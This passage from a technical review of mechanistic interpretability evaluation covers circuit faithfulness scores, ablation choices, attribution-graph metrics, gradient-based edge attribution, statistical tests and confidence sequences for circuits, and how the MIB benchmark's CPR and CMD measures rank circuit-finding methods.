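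A correct explanation can fail the two-value test. For example, one node in a circuit that counts brackets has three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Describing it would take a hypothesis with three classes, which a two-value test doesn't allow. The difficulty with irrelevant nodes is more serious because it suggests that variation outside the circuit still affects the answer.

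Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation. They argue that unusual activations outside the circuit matter only if the circuit depends on them, and that such activations should hurt performance far more often than they help, so unpredictable effects would make circuits look worse rather than better. They also give an example of what patching with matched prompts can miss. In one task, the model must recall whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching leaves out the part of the circuit that copies the name.

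The last point is a good reason not to rely on matched prompts alone, but random resampling would also avoid that problem. The argument about unusual activations would be stronger if they had fixed the circuits in advance. Their search selected circuits for performing well when everything outside them was set to its average, so it would have favoured any circuit that those averages happened to help. They also rescaled the final logits after pruning and were unsure whether this was justified. They concede that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

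The best evidence for the bracket-counting circuit comes from testing the intact model, without ablation. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal over all the text so far, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The intact model did fail to close long nested lists correctly, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This supports the claim that the circuit averages, but it doesn't show that the circuit is complete.

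Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability, so researchers can't build frontier models this way.

### Learned features and what they leave out

For ordinary networks, researchers often build circuits from learned features instead of neurons, because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a few features, many of which have a recognisable meaning, but their sum never matches the activation exactly:

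activation = features + reconstruction error

If an activation is (4, 2, 1) and the features add up to (4, 1.5, 0), the error is (0, 0.5, 1). Dropping this error changes what the later layers receive. Keeping it preserves the network's behaviour but leaves part of the computation unexplained.

Sparse feature circuits, a method from 2024, treat the error, the part of the activation that the features miss, as an extra node. Researchers estimate its effect as they would a feature's, then keep or ablate it. This makes the error visible, but a circuit can score well because of error nodes that nobody understands. Suppose the network's logit difference is 4 and falls to 0 with everything ablated. If a circuit recovers 3.6 with its error nodes and 2.4 without them, its faithfulness scores are 90% and 60%. Only the second score measures what the features do alone, so a paper should report both.

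Such circuits can also be hard to read. Gao and colleagues say earlier feature circuits needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a behaviour.

### The scores of attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs also use learned features, but each graph explains the network's output on a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network of features that imitates the original network's MLP layers. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The graph shows how the words in the prompt influence the features, and how the features influence one another and the answer. Error nodes represent the part of the MLP output that the transcoder fails to reproduce.

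To score a graph, they take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the total influence of each node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, A covers direct connections, A² covers paths of two steps, and so on. They then compute two scores:

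- The completeness score is the share of nodes' inputs that comes from features or words instead of errors, with more weight on nodes that influence the answer more.
- The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the answer that comes from the words in the prompt along paths free of errors.

Suppose every node gets 80% of its input from features or words and 20% from errors. Completeness is then 80%. The share that avoids errors at every step is 0.8², or 64%, for two-step paths and 0.8⁴, or 41%, for four-step paths. The replacement score is therefore stricter than completeness, and it falls as paths get longer.

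On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A version with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer version and 3.7 in the per-layer version. Raising each completeness score to the power of its average path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the published replacement scores. The comparison is rough because it mixes two prompts, but it suggests that shorter paths account for most of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage.

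A later study, *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, simplified graphs for two circuits that recall capital cities in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The graphs averaged 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement. These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, since the models, transcoders and prompts all differ. Pruning also affects the scores, because removed nodes count as errors. On one of Anthropic's prompts, completeness fell from 0.87 to 0.70 when the graph was cut from 236 nodes to 55, and to 0.58 when it was cut to 27.

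### Scoring the substitute instead of the network

Ameisen and colleagues compute both scores without ablating anything in the original network. They use a substitute that holds attention patterns fixed and adds back the transcoder's errors. Its output matches the original's exactly on the chosen prompt, but only because they built it to. The scores measure how much of the substitute's computation runs through features, not whether the original network computes the answer in the same way.

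A graph can have a higher replacement score and still describe the network less accurately. On a prompt about capital cities, the per-layer version of the graph shows seven successive steps made up of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version merges them into features in the first layer. The cross-layer version also hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. If the original network works through these steps, merging them raises the replacement score but makes the graph less accurate.

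The graph also doesn't explain how attention patterns form. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer but doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. Neither score penalises this omission, because the substitute model takes the attention pattern as given.

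Ameisen and colleagues therefore also checked the substitute against the original network. When they ablated one feature and measured the change in another, the graph's influence values had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real effects. They also made the same change in both models. One layer later, the effects had similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Without the error corrections and fixed attention, the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on only 50% of test prompts.

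These checks give reasonable support for short stretches of a graph and less for long chains. They are closer to a faithfulness score than the replacement and completeness scores, because they involve changing the original network.

### Patching a direction that the network never uses

Most of the methods described so far require researchers to know where in the network to look. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers can miss real structure if they test the wrong match between variables and neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) avoids this by learning which direction in the activations to swap, though a search can also find structure that the network doesn't have.

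Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that swapping the value along one direction can succeed through a dormant pathway, like the hidden pathways described earlier. In a minimal example, an activation has two coordinates, p and q. The first, p, is 1 when the right name is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later layer uses it. The second, q, is always 0, although changing it would change the output. The name reaches the output by another route, r, which is also 1 or −1, and the output is r + 2q.

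On a "John" prompt, the activation is (−1, 0) and the output is −1. We then replace the activation's value along the diagonal direction, which combines p and q equally, with the value from a "Mary" prompt. The two activations differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). The new activation is (0, 1), so the output becomes −1 + 2 = 1, which means "Mary". The swap worked by turning a difference in p, which does not affect the output, into a value of q that never occurs naturally, yet it makes the diagonal appear to store the name.

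Patching the whole activation reveals the problem here, because it gives (1, 0) and leaves the output at −1. If patching part of an activation changes the answer but patching the whole activation doesn't, that is a warning sign of a dormant pathway. It isn't proof, since the rest of the activation might carry information that counteracts the change.

Wu and colleagues replied by disputing how common such cases are in practice. Their challenge is fair, because a constructed example shows only that the problem is possible. DAS readily used the pathways that Liu and Chen planted, but their tests of unmodified models partly support Wu and colleagues. When Liu and Chen barred DAS in Pythia-6.9B from the largest direction of variation and from the direction it had already found, none of its 2,232 successes relied on neurons outside their natural ranges. Qwen2.5-7B did produce the suspicious cases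 described earlier, so this result can't be assumed to hold for every model.

Liu and Chen found a partial remedy. In GPT-2 with planted pathways, they added a training penalty that keeps the activity of later layers close to normal, and the share of DAS successes that depended mainly on those pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty did not help when they barred DAS from the direction that actually carried the information.

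### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS can only rotate an activation's coordinates before making a swap. Geiger and colleagues worry that linear maps alone might miss real structure, so their theory also permits non-linear ones. This is risky because, according to Liu and Chen's summary of Sutter and colleagues (2025), a sufficiently expressive map can align any network with any algorithm.

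Suppose each of the 1,000 possible inputs to the three-digit addition network produces a different activation at some layer. A flexible map can then work like a lookup table, identifying each input from its activation. For the swap above, it would identify the base as (1, 2, 3) and the source as (4, 5, 9), compute the algorithm's prediction, 12, and insert the activation for (4, 5, 3). The network then outputs 12. Interchange intervention accuracy can reach 100% even if the network never computes a + b, because the map computes it instead.

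One response is to allow only simple maps. This prevents lookup tables, but it makes the score depend on an assumption about how networks store information, which Geiger and colleagues wanted to avoid. They treat the usefulness of any particular breakdown into features as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. But if the map can fit anything, high interchange accuracy barely tests that hypothesis. Testing on new inputs is a further safeguard, though a flexible map might still pass by learning a general rule for reading the input.

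A more direct check is to fit the same kind of map to an algorithm the network is known not to use, or to a network with random weights. If a rotation reaches 95% for the proposed algorithm and 30% for the wrong one, the difference is evidence for the proposal. If a more flexible map reaches 95% for both, its score gives no reason to prefer either.

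## Sampling error and statistical tests

A faithfulness score is an average over a sample of prompts, so another sample from the same task would give a different score. In Miller and colleagues' retest of the GPT-2 circuit, the widest spread across the middle half of the prompts was 50 points. If the scores for individual prompts follow a bell curve, that spread implies a standard deviation of about 37 points. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts. With 100 prompts it would be 3.7 points, and a 95% confidence interval would extend about 7 points either side of the average.

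Sampling also affects which circuit a search finds. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change because a component's effect differs between prompts, because most search methods only approximate that effect, and because researchers choose different settings.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Patching every edge of GPT-2 small separately takes 32,491 runs for each pair of prompts. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate called edge attribution patching (EAP). If z is an edge's activation, the estimated change in the output Y from noising that edge is

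(z on the corrupted prompt − z on the clean prompt) · (gradient of Y with respect to z on the clean prompt)

The gradient is the rate at which Y changes as z starts to move from its value in the clean run, so the formula is a linear approximation around that run. Scoring every edge takes only one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients together.

The linear approximation can be badly wrong. Suppose z is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and Y equals z up to a maximum of 1. Noising the edge lowers Y from 1 to 0. But Y is flat at z = 2, so the gradient there is zero and EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

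*Have Faith in Faithfulness* reduces this problem with integrated gradients, in a variant called EAP-IG. It averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts' token vectors:

(z corrupted − z clean) · (1/m) × (sum of the gradients at m steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one)

The paper's method uses five steps, so z in the example might take the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the others, so its average is 0.4 and the estimate is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8, which is much closer to −1. With the blends, researchers can also use KL divergence as the output measure. This doesn't work with EAP, because the divergence is at its minimum in the unpatched run and every gradient there is zero.

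On the Python documentation task, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variance in the exact patching scores, and concluded that EAP overestimated effects about twofold. EAP still recovered the edges of three published circuits better overall than an older automated search that used exact patching. EAP-IG usually finds more faithful circuits than EAP, but it doesn't approximate the exact scores accurately either.

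### How much the circuits change

Méloux and colleagues first computed exact edge effects in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For example, an edge with effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three prompts has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. The estimates generally had smaller standard deviations than the exact effects, but their means were smaller by an even larger factor.

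An average can be reliable even when results vary between prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of 5% of the mean. But circuit searches use such averages to decide whether to include each of thousands of edges, and a 5% error is enough to swap edges whose scores are close to the cutoff.

To measure the effect on circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples by resampling the one available. Suppose five prompts score 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, which average 0.70. Drawing five of these scores at random, with repeats allowed, might give 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7, which average 0.58. Another draw might average 0.82. The spread of many such averages shows how far off the original average could be. They drew 100 resamples of each task's prompts and ran the whole circuit search on each one,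 using EAP-IG.

They compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, the overlap measure that Li and Subramani used, applied here to edges. It is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of the circuits. For example, if two circuits have 25 edges each and share 18, together they contain 32 different edges, and the index is 18/32, or about 0.56. That is close to the average the researchers found, 0.561, across eight combinations of model and task. These are shown here with the share of prompts on which the circuits' answers differed from the network's.

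| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.67 (11%) | 0.39 (66%) | 0.34 (69%) |
| Later year | – | 0.42 (21%) | 0.33 (21%) |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 (8%) | 0.66 (80%) | 0.69 (75%) |

In four of the six Llama cases, the circuits disagreed with the network on about two thirds or more of the prompts. Instability in these cases may only show that the search failed, since nobody would propose such a circuit as an explanation. The later-year circuits are stronger evidence of instability because they disagreed with the network on only 21% of prompts, yet overlapped less than most of the others.

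Circuits varied less when the researchers paraphrased the prompts or generated new datasets (average indices of 0.80 and 0.79) than when they resampled the same prompts. This is surprising because a new dataset also has sampling error, so it should produce at least as much variation. In some cases the circuits from new datasets were also far better. For example, disagreement with the network fell from 66% to 15% for the indirect object task in Llama-3.2-1B. The experiments therefore probably differed in some way besides the source of the variation, and 0.561 may overstate how unstable a well-run search is.

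Settings mattered at least as much as prompts. For the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the researchers ran seven versions of the search that differed in the gradient method, the replacement values and the way of combining scores across prompts. Six of the seven circuits performed almost identically, disagreeing with the network on 19–20% of prompts. But the Jaccard indices between the most typical of the seven circuits and the others were only 0.09 to 0.57. Differences in size explain part of this. The lowest index is for circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared three edges, and it could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller.

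The searches did not pick edges at random, though. Across 330 circuits for the same task in GPT-2 small, found with many combinations of settings and resampled prompts, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared. Four of them appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A few edges seem to recur consistently while the rest vary, but the Jaccard index does not separate these groups because it counts every edge equally.

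Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two circuits of 25 edges each would have to share at least 23 to exceed 0.8. Only one of the eight cases in the table meets this threshold. The researchers note that their study covers only one family of search methods and three simple tasks, and that they could compute exact effects only for GPT-2 small. They also caution that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally valid, because better estimates might remove some of it.

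### Testing a circuit against a null hypothesis

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests whether a given circuit has the properties an ideal circuit should have. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that researchers keep unless the data would be very unlikely if it were true. In each of the paper's three strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good.

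- **Equivalence.** The null hypothesis is that the circuit outscores the full network on about half of the prompts (between 40% and 60% in the experiments). If the circuit merely adds random error, it should do better than the network as often as it does worse.
- **Independence.** The null hypothesis is that, once the circuit has been removed, the remaining network's score on a prompt is unrelated to the full network's score. Any relationship means that the complement still holds information about the task. To find out how strong a relationship chance would produce, the researchers repeatedly shuffle the pairing of the two sets of scores.
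- **Minimality.** The null hypothesis is that removing a given edge changes the circuit's score more than removing an irrelevant edge does, at least 90% of the time. For a supply of irrelevant edges, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove one of the new edges. If they test 100 edges at a 5% error rate, they require a result with a probability below 0.05% for each edge, so that the chance of any false alarm stays below 5%.

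The results cover six circuits, all of which researchers had already described by 2024.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation, in a small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

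The failures on minimality were substantial. The researchers could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect object circuit and about half from the later-year circuit without making either less faithful. Unlike Wang and colleagues' minimality test, which all 26 heads passed, this test removes a single edge from an otherwise intact circuit, so it will reject some backups.

A pass is weaker evidence than a fail, because a circuit can pass for lack of data. Suppose a circuit outscores the network on 8 of 10 prompts. If its true rate of outscoring the network were 60%, it would do so on 8 or more of 10 prompts about 17% of the time, so it passes the equivalence test. If it outscores the network on 80 of 100 prompts, the corresponding probability is far below 1%, so it fails. The paper acknowledges that it did not study how often its equivalence and independence tests miss a bad circuit.

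The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences. It fails a circuit whose logit difference is 0.001 above the model's on every prompt, but passes one whose logit difference is 3 above the model's on half the prompts and 3 below on the rest. I would therefore give these failures less weight than the measured distances between outputs.

The paper also has more lenient tests that compare a circuit with 100 random ones. A circuit has to beat 96 of them to show that it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. The two GPT-2 circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the network's edges. The circuits in the small transformers passed against random circuits with 30% of the edges. The published circuits are therefore better than chance, but this is a low bar, because a random circuit that omits a tenth of the edges will often break something the task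 needs.

Méloux and colleagues (2026) point out that these tests apply to one fixed circuit. A circuit could pass all three even if the search would have found quite different edges using another sample of prompts.

### Confidence intervals for researchers who look early

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if researchers fix the number of prompts in advance. But they often check the score after 100 prompts, then after 200, and stop when it looks good. Each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true score, so the overall error rate rises above 5%.

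*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (CIF) replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has a 95% chance of containing the true average at every sample size at once. Researchers can then stop whenever they like. The simplest version divides the 5% error rate among all possible sample sizes. For a score between 0 and 1, the interval after n prompts extends

√(log(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

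on either side of the average. The δₙ add up to 0.05. After 2,000 prompts this gives 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the corresponding interval with a fixed sample size, so the freedom to look early more than doubles the width.

A second version, which recovers most of that loss, uses an imaginary gambler who bets against each possible value of the average. If a value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. Researchers therefore reject any value against which the gambler reaches that total, and the remaining values form the interval. The gambler wins quickly when scores vary little, and for circuits on the indirect object task the interval after 2,000 prompts extended only about 0.005 in either direction.

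CIF also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose a failure. Suppose two kinds of intervention should count equally, and the circuit scores 0.6 on one and 1.0 on the other, for a true average of 0.8. If 80% of the tests use the harder kind, the plain average drops to 0.68. Weighting each result by its intended share divided by its actual share (0.5/0.8 for the harder kind and 0.5/0.2 for the easier kind) brings the average back to 0.8. In experiments on small image classifiers, choosing interventions based on past failures helped find weaknesses but made high scores slower to confirm.

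For a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small, the betting method needed 102 prompt pairs to establish that the average score was at least 0.90, while the simple method needed 1,875. To establish an average of at least 0.95, the betting method needed 357 pairs.

These guarantees cover the average of the chosen score for the stated prompts and interventions, but they don't show that the score measures the right thing. In GPT-2, for example, three name mover heads alone scored 0.964, although they leave out every stage that detects the repeated name. The test denoises the heads, so it can't detect missing early stages. The score also caps recovery at 100%, so it doesn't register overshoot. A circuit that recovers 150% of the behaviour on half the prompts and 90% on the rest would score 95%. A narrow interval around 0.964 is accurate for the average score, but it doesn't make it nearly certain that three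 heads explain the task.

### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee about which edges belong in a circuit, whereas CIF's guarantee is about the circuit's score. The method deletes each prompt from the dataset with a fixed probability, runs an existing circuit search on the remaining prompts, and repeats this 1,000 times. Each run counts as a vote for or against every edge. An edge enters the circuit if its share of votes in favour is very clearly above a set threshold, such as 90%, and is ruled out if the share against it is very clearly above the same threshold. The method makes no decision about the other edges and leaves them out of the circuit.

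The guarantee holds because adding, removing or replacing r prompts can affect a run only if it keeps at least one of the changed prompts. If a run deletes each prompt with probability p, it deletes all r of them with probability pʳ, so an edge's share of the votes can move by at most 1 − pʳ. For the indirect object task, p was 0.95 and the threshold was 90%. Nine changes can move the share by at most 37 percentage points, from 90% to 53%, which is still a majority. Ten changes could push it just below half.

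The proof by Anani and colleagues shows only that a certified edge keeps its majority, which is weaker than their claim that the circuit is guaranteed to stay the same. An edge whose share of the votes fell to 53% would keep its majority but miss the 90% threshold, so rerunning the method on the changed dataset could drop it. The guarantee also doesn't cover undecided edges, and one with 89% of the votes might enter the circuit after a small change to the dataset.

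The strongest guarantees also require the search to work with very little data. For the later-year task, the guarantee covers 50 or more changes to a dataset of 100 prompts, but only because the method deletes 99% of the prompts, leaving about one per run on average. The final circuits therefore keep only the edges that the search finds from almost any single prompt. This may be a good way to locate a stable core. On the three GPT-2 tasks, the circuits had 38–75% fewer edges than EAP-IG's and the same perfect accuracy.

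The guarantee does not cover faithfulness, since a search that always returned the same arbitrary edges would be perfectly stable. The paper's image results show that certified circuits can behave very differently from the network. On a set of photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues count this as a success, but each circuit was built for one kind of object and tested only on pictures of that object, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. The circuits' high accuracy also makes them a poor explanation of a network that gets most of these pictures wrong.

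### Comparing two circuits on the same prompts

Researchers who compare two circuits often give each score its own error bar and treat overlapping bars as a tie, which can hide a clear difference. Suppose a researcher runs two circuits, A and B, on the same six prompts and measures how far each circuit's logit difference is from the network's.

| Prompt | Error of A | Error of B | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
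| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Average | 1.15 | 1.30 | 0.15 |
| 95% interval | 0.35 to 1.95 | 0.48 to 2.12 | 0.09 to 0.21 |

The separate intervals overlap almost completely, yet A is closer to the network on every prompt. The intervals are wide because some prompts are hard for both circuits, and that tells us nothing about which circuit is better. Subtracting prompt by prompt removes the shared difficulty. In general,

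variance of (B − A) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Here the two variances are 0.587 and 0.612 and the covariance is 0.598, so the variance of the difference is only 0.003. Comparing separate error bars ignores the covariance. Pairing helps whenever the two circuits tend to do poorly on the same prompts, which is likely if they share many edges.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* recommends paired comparisons and reports one for two ways of shrinking an image classifier. The two smaller classifiers matched the original's answers on 55.9% and 52.1% of tests, each with a margin of 4.6 points, so the separate intervals overlapped. The paired difference was 3.3 points. The betting method gave this difference a margin of 1.6 points, small enough to establish which classifier was better. The simple method gave a margin of 6.7 points, which was too wide, because it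 doesn't account for how much pairing reduces the variation.

A paired interval is valid only for two circuits chosen before the comparison. If researchers try 20 circuits and report the best, its lead will be partly luck. They can allow for this by dividing the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons, or by choosing two circuits on one set of prompts and comparing them on another. Using a second set also helps avoid favouring a circuit that was fitted too closely to the prompts used to find it.

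## Ranking rival circuits

A circuit that includes more of the network usually reproduces more of its behaviour, so it isn't fair to compare the faithfulness scores of two circuits of very different sizes. Researchers therefore either match rival circuits in size or compare them at many sizes.

### One curve, two areas

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares circuit-finding methods across a range of circuit sizes. Each method scores every edge or component for importance, and the benchmark uses the highest-scoring ones to build nine circuits, which keep between 0.1% and 50% of the network's edges. It counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, so the sizes of circuits made of heads and circuits made of edges can be compared. It plots faithfulness against the share of edges kept.

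MIB reduces this curve to two numbers. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, then

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is ideal. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) suggest using CPR to find circuits that make a network do well at a task, and CMD to explain what the network does, including what it does badly.

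Suppose two methods each produce circuits at four evenly spaced sizes.

| Share of edges kept | Faithfulness, method A | Faithfulness, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPR | 0.925 | 1.125 |
| CMD | 0.075 | 0.375 |

B ranks higher on CPR because two of its circuits overshoot the network, scoring above 1, while A ranks higher on CMD because its circuits score close to 1. The two rankings can differ only if some circuit scores above 1, because otherwise CMD is exactly 1 − CPR. CMD is also never smaller than the gap between CPR and 1, so a CPR far above 1 guarantees a poor CMD for the same circuits.

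*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method that learns importance scores by training, and reports that the edge version ranked first on the leaderboard in September 2026 with an average score of 5.6. That score must be a CPR, since a good CMD is close to 0. Its circuits therefore recover, on average, more than five times the behaviour they are supposed to explain, and their average CMD must be at least 4.6, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits.

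In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured both areas, CPR and CMD, for the published Matryoshka circuits of whole components on 12 combinations of model and task. They compared these with circuits from their own method, JuntaLearner, which learns which sets of components do the most damage when noised together. The Matryoshka circuits had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot, but their average CMD was about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner's.

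Both areas also give very little weight to small circuits, which are the ones a person might understand. Circuits with up to 1% of the edges contribute only 1% of the area. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare two methods on subject–verb agreement in a Qwen model. The first recovers much of the behaviour even with its smallest circuits, while the second recovers nothing until its circuits contain about 1% of the network, then overshoots 100%. The second method wins narrowly on both CPR (1.01 to 0.94) and CMD (0.05 to 0.06). When they averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%, the first method won by 0.76 to 0.59. However, their version caps each score at 1, so a circuit that recovers 300% of the behaviour counts as perfect.

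### The leading methods

In 2025, MIB's organisers ran a shared task in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The table shows results on hidden test prompts for three combinations of model and task that several entries covered. Each cell gives CMD, then CPR.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
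| Random scores | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.72, 0.28 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03, 1.85 | 0.02, 1.63 | 0.08, 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03, 2.43 | 0.02, 1.88 | 0.04, 1.19 |
| Edges with a stable sign | 0.02, 1.89 | 0.01, 1.71 | 0.08, 1.04 |
| Whole paths (IPE) | 0.02, 2.24 | 0.57, 0.35 | 0.54, 0.45 |

The hybrid ensemble averages the scores of four existing methods. The "stable sign" entry resamples the training prompts, drops edges that help on some resamples and hurt on others, and controls the proportion of helpful edges it keeps. IPE scores complete routes from input to output instead of single edges.

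A CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 can't come from the same circuits, because a CPR of 2.43 implies a CMD of at least 1.43. The entries must have used a different set of circuits for each measure. Keeping only edges that favour the right answer raises CPR, while also keeping edges that oppose it brings CMD closer to 0. Someone who sees the two scores side by side could easily assume that a single circuit achieved both.

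*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), which describes the hybrid ensemble, reports that the ensemble had the best overall result on both measures. Arad and colleagues give it first place on CPR but single out the stable-sign entry for CMD. Both accounts fit the table. The stable-sign entry has the lower CMD on two of the three combinations, but the ensemble's lead on multiple choice gives it the lower average (0.030 versus 0.037). That lead was measured on a test set of 50 prompts. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, nearly every serious method now has a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish between them there.

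A method can also do well on one model and poorly on another. IPE ties for the best CMD in the table on GPT-2 small but is not far from random on Qwen-2.5. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues suspect in *IPE* (2025) that their search finds too few edges in a network with more layers. Arora and colleagues report that RelP, a more recent method, had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two.

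### Overlap with a known circuit

Another way to rank circuits is to compare their parts with those of a circuit researchers already trust. *IBCircuit* (2026) treats this as a classification problem, in which a method labels each of the network's components as inside or outside the known circuit. Suppose a network has 10,000 edges and the known circuit has 100. If a method returns 120 edges, of which 60 are in the known circuit, its true positive rate is 60/100, or 60%, and its false positive rate is 60/9,900, or about 0.6%.

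Overlap and faithfulness can lead to different conclusions about a circuit. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* found that EAP and EAP-IG circuits both shared most of their nodes with circuits researchers had found by patching, but the EAP circuits were less faithful. It concluded that studies comparing mechanisms should measure faithfulness instead of overlap.

A method's overlap with a known circuit can differ greatly from its faithfulness score. If the circuit is a chain of 20 edges and a method misses one, the overlap is 95% but the signal never reaches the output. If the known circuit has two interchangeable routes of 10 edges each, a method that finds only one has an overlap of 50% and a faithfulness score of 100%. High overlap is least informative when measured on nodes, since a circuit can contain all the right nodes but connect them wrongly. Brunello and colleagues recovered 97.5% of the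 nodes in the GPT-2 circuit but only 47.6% of its edges, yet a version of their method had one of the best MIB scores on that task.

Overlap also assumes that the known circuit is right, and for trained networks nobody can prove this. InterpBench, a set of small transformers with built-in circuits, is meant to solve this problem. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), its makers take a model compiled with Tracr and train a new transformer to do the same computation in the same places, but with weights more like those of an ordinary network. This should make its models a more realistic test than Tracr's own, most of which have practically no interactions between components.

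MIB includes InterpBench, where it measures how well each method ranks the true edges above the others. EAP with mean ablation scored 0.78 there, ahead of a version of EAP-IG with 0.71. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the same version of EAP-IG was far ahead, with a CMD of 0.03 against 0.29 for EAP with mean ablation (lower is better). These results come from different networks, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they show that a method that is better at recovering a planted circuit may not find a more faithful circuit in a trained network.

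### When the score picks the worse circuit

All these rankings assume that a better circuit will get a better score. In October 2026, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues) tested that assumption on ten InterpBench models and four tasks with published circuits: indirect objects, later years (usually called Greater-Than), Python documentation, and acronym completion.

They always compared circuits of equal size, and measured two things for each one:

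- **F, the validation score**, is the negative KL divergence between the network's output distribution and the circuit's, averaged over 100 prompts. They computed it under resample, mean and zero ablation.
- **Q, the held-out agreement**, is the share of answers on 100 new prompts for which the circuit's top answer matches the network's, including the network's mistakes. They always measured it under resample ablation. For Greater-Than, Q is instead the share of answers that name a valid later year.

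If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W is the one with the lower Q, the score misranks the pair when

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

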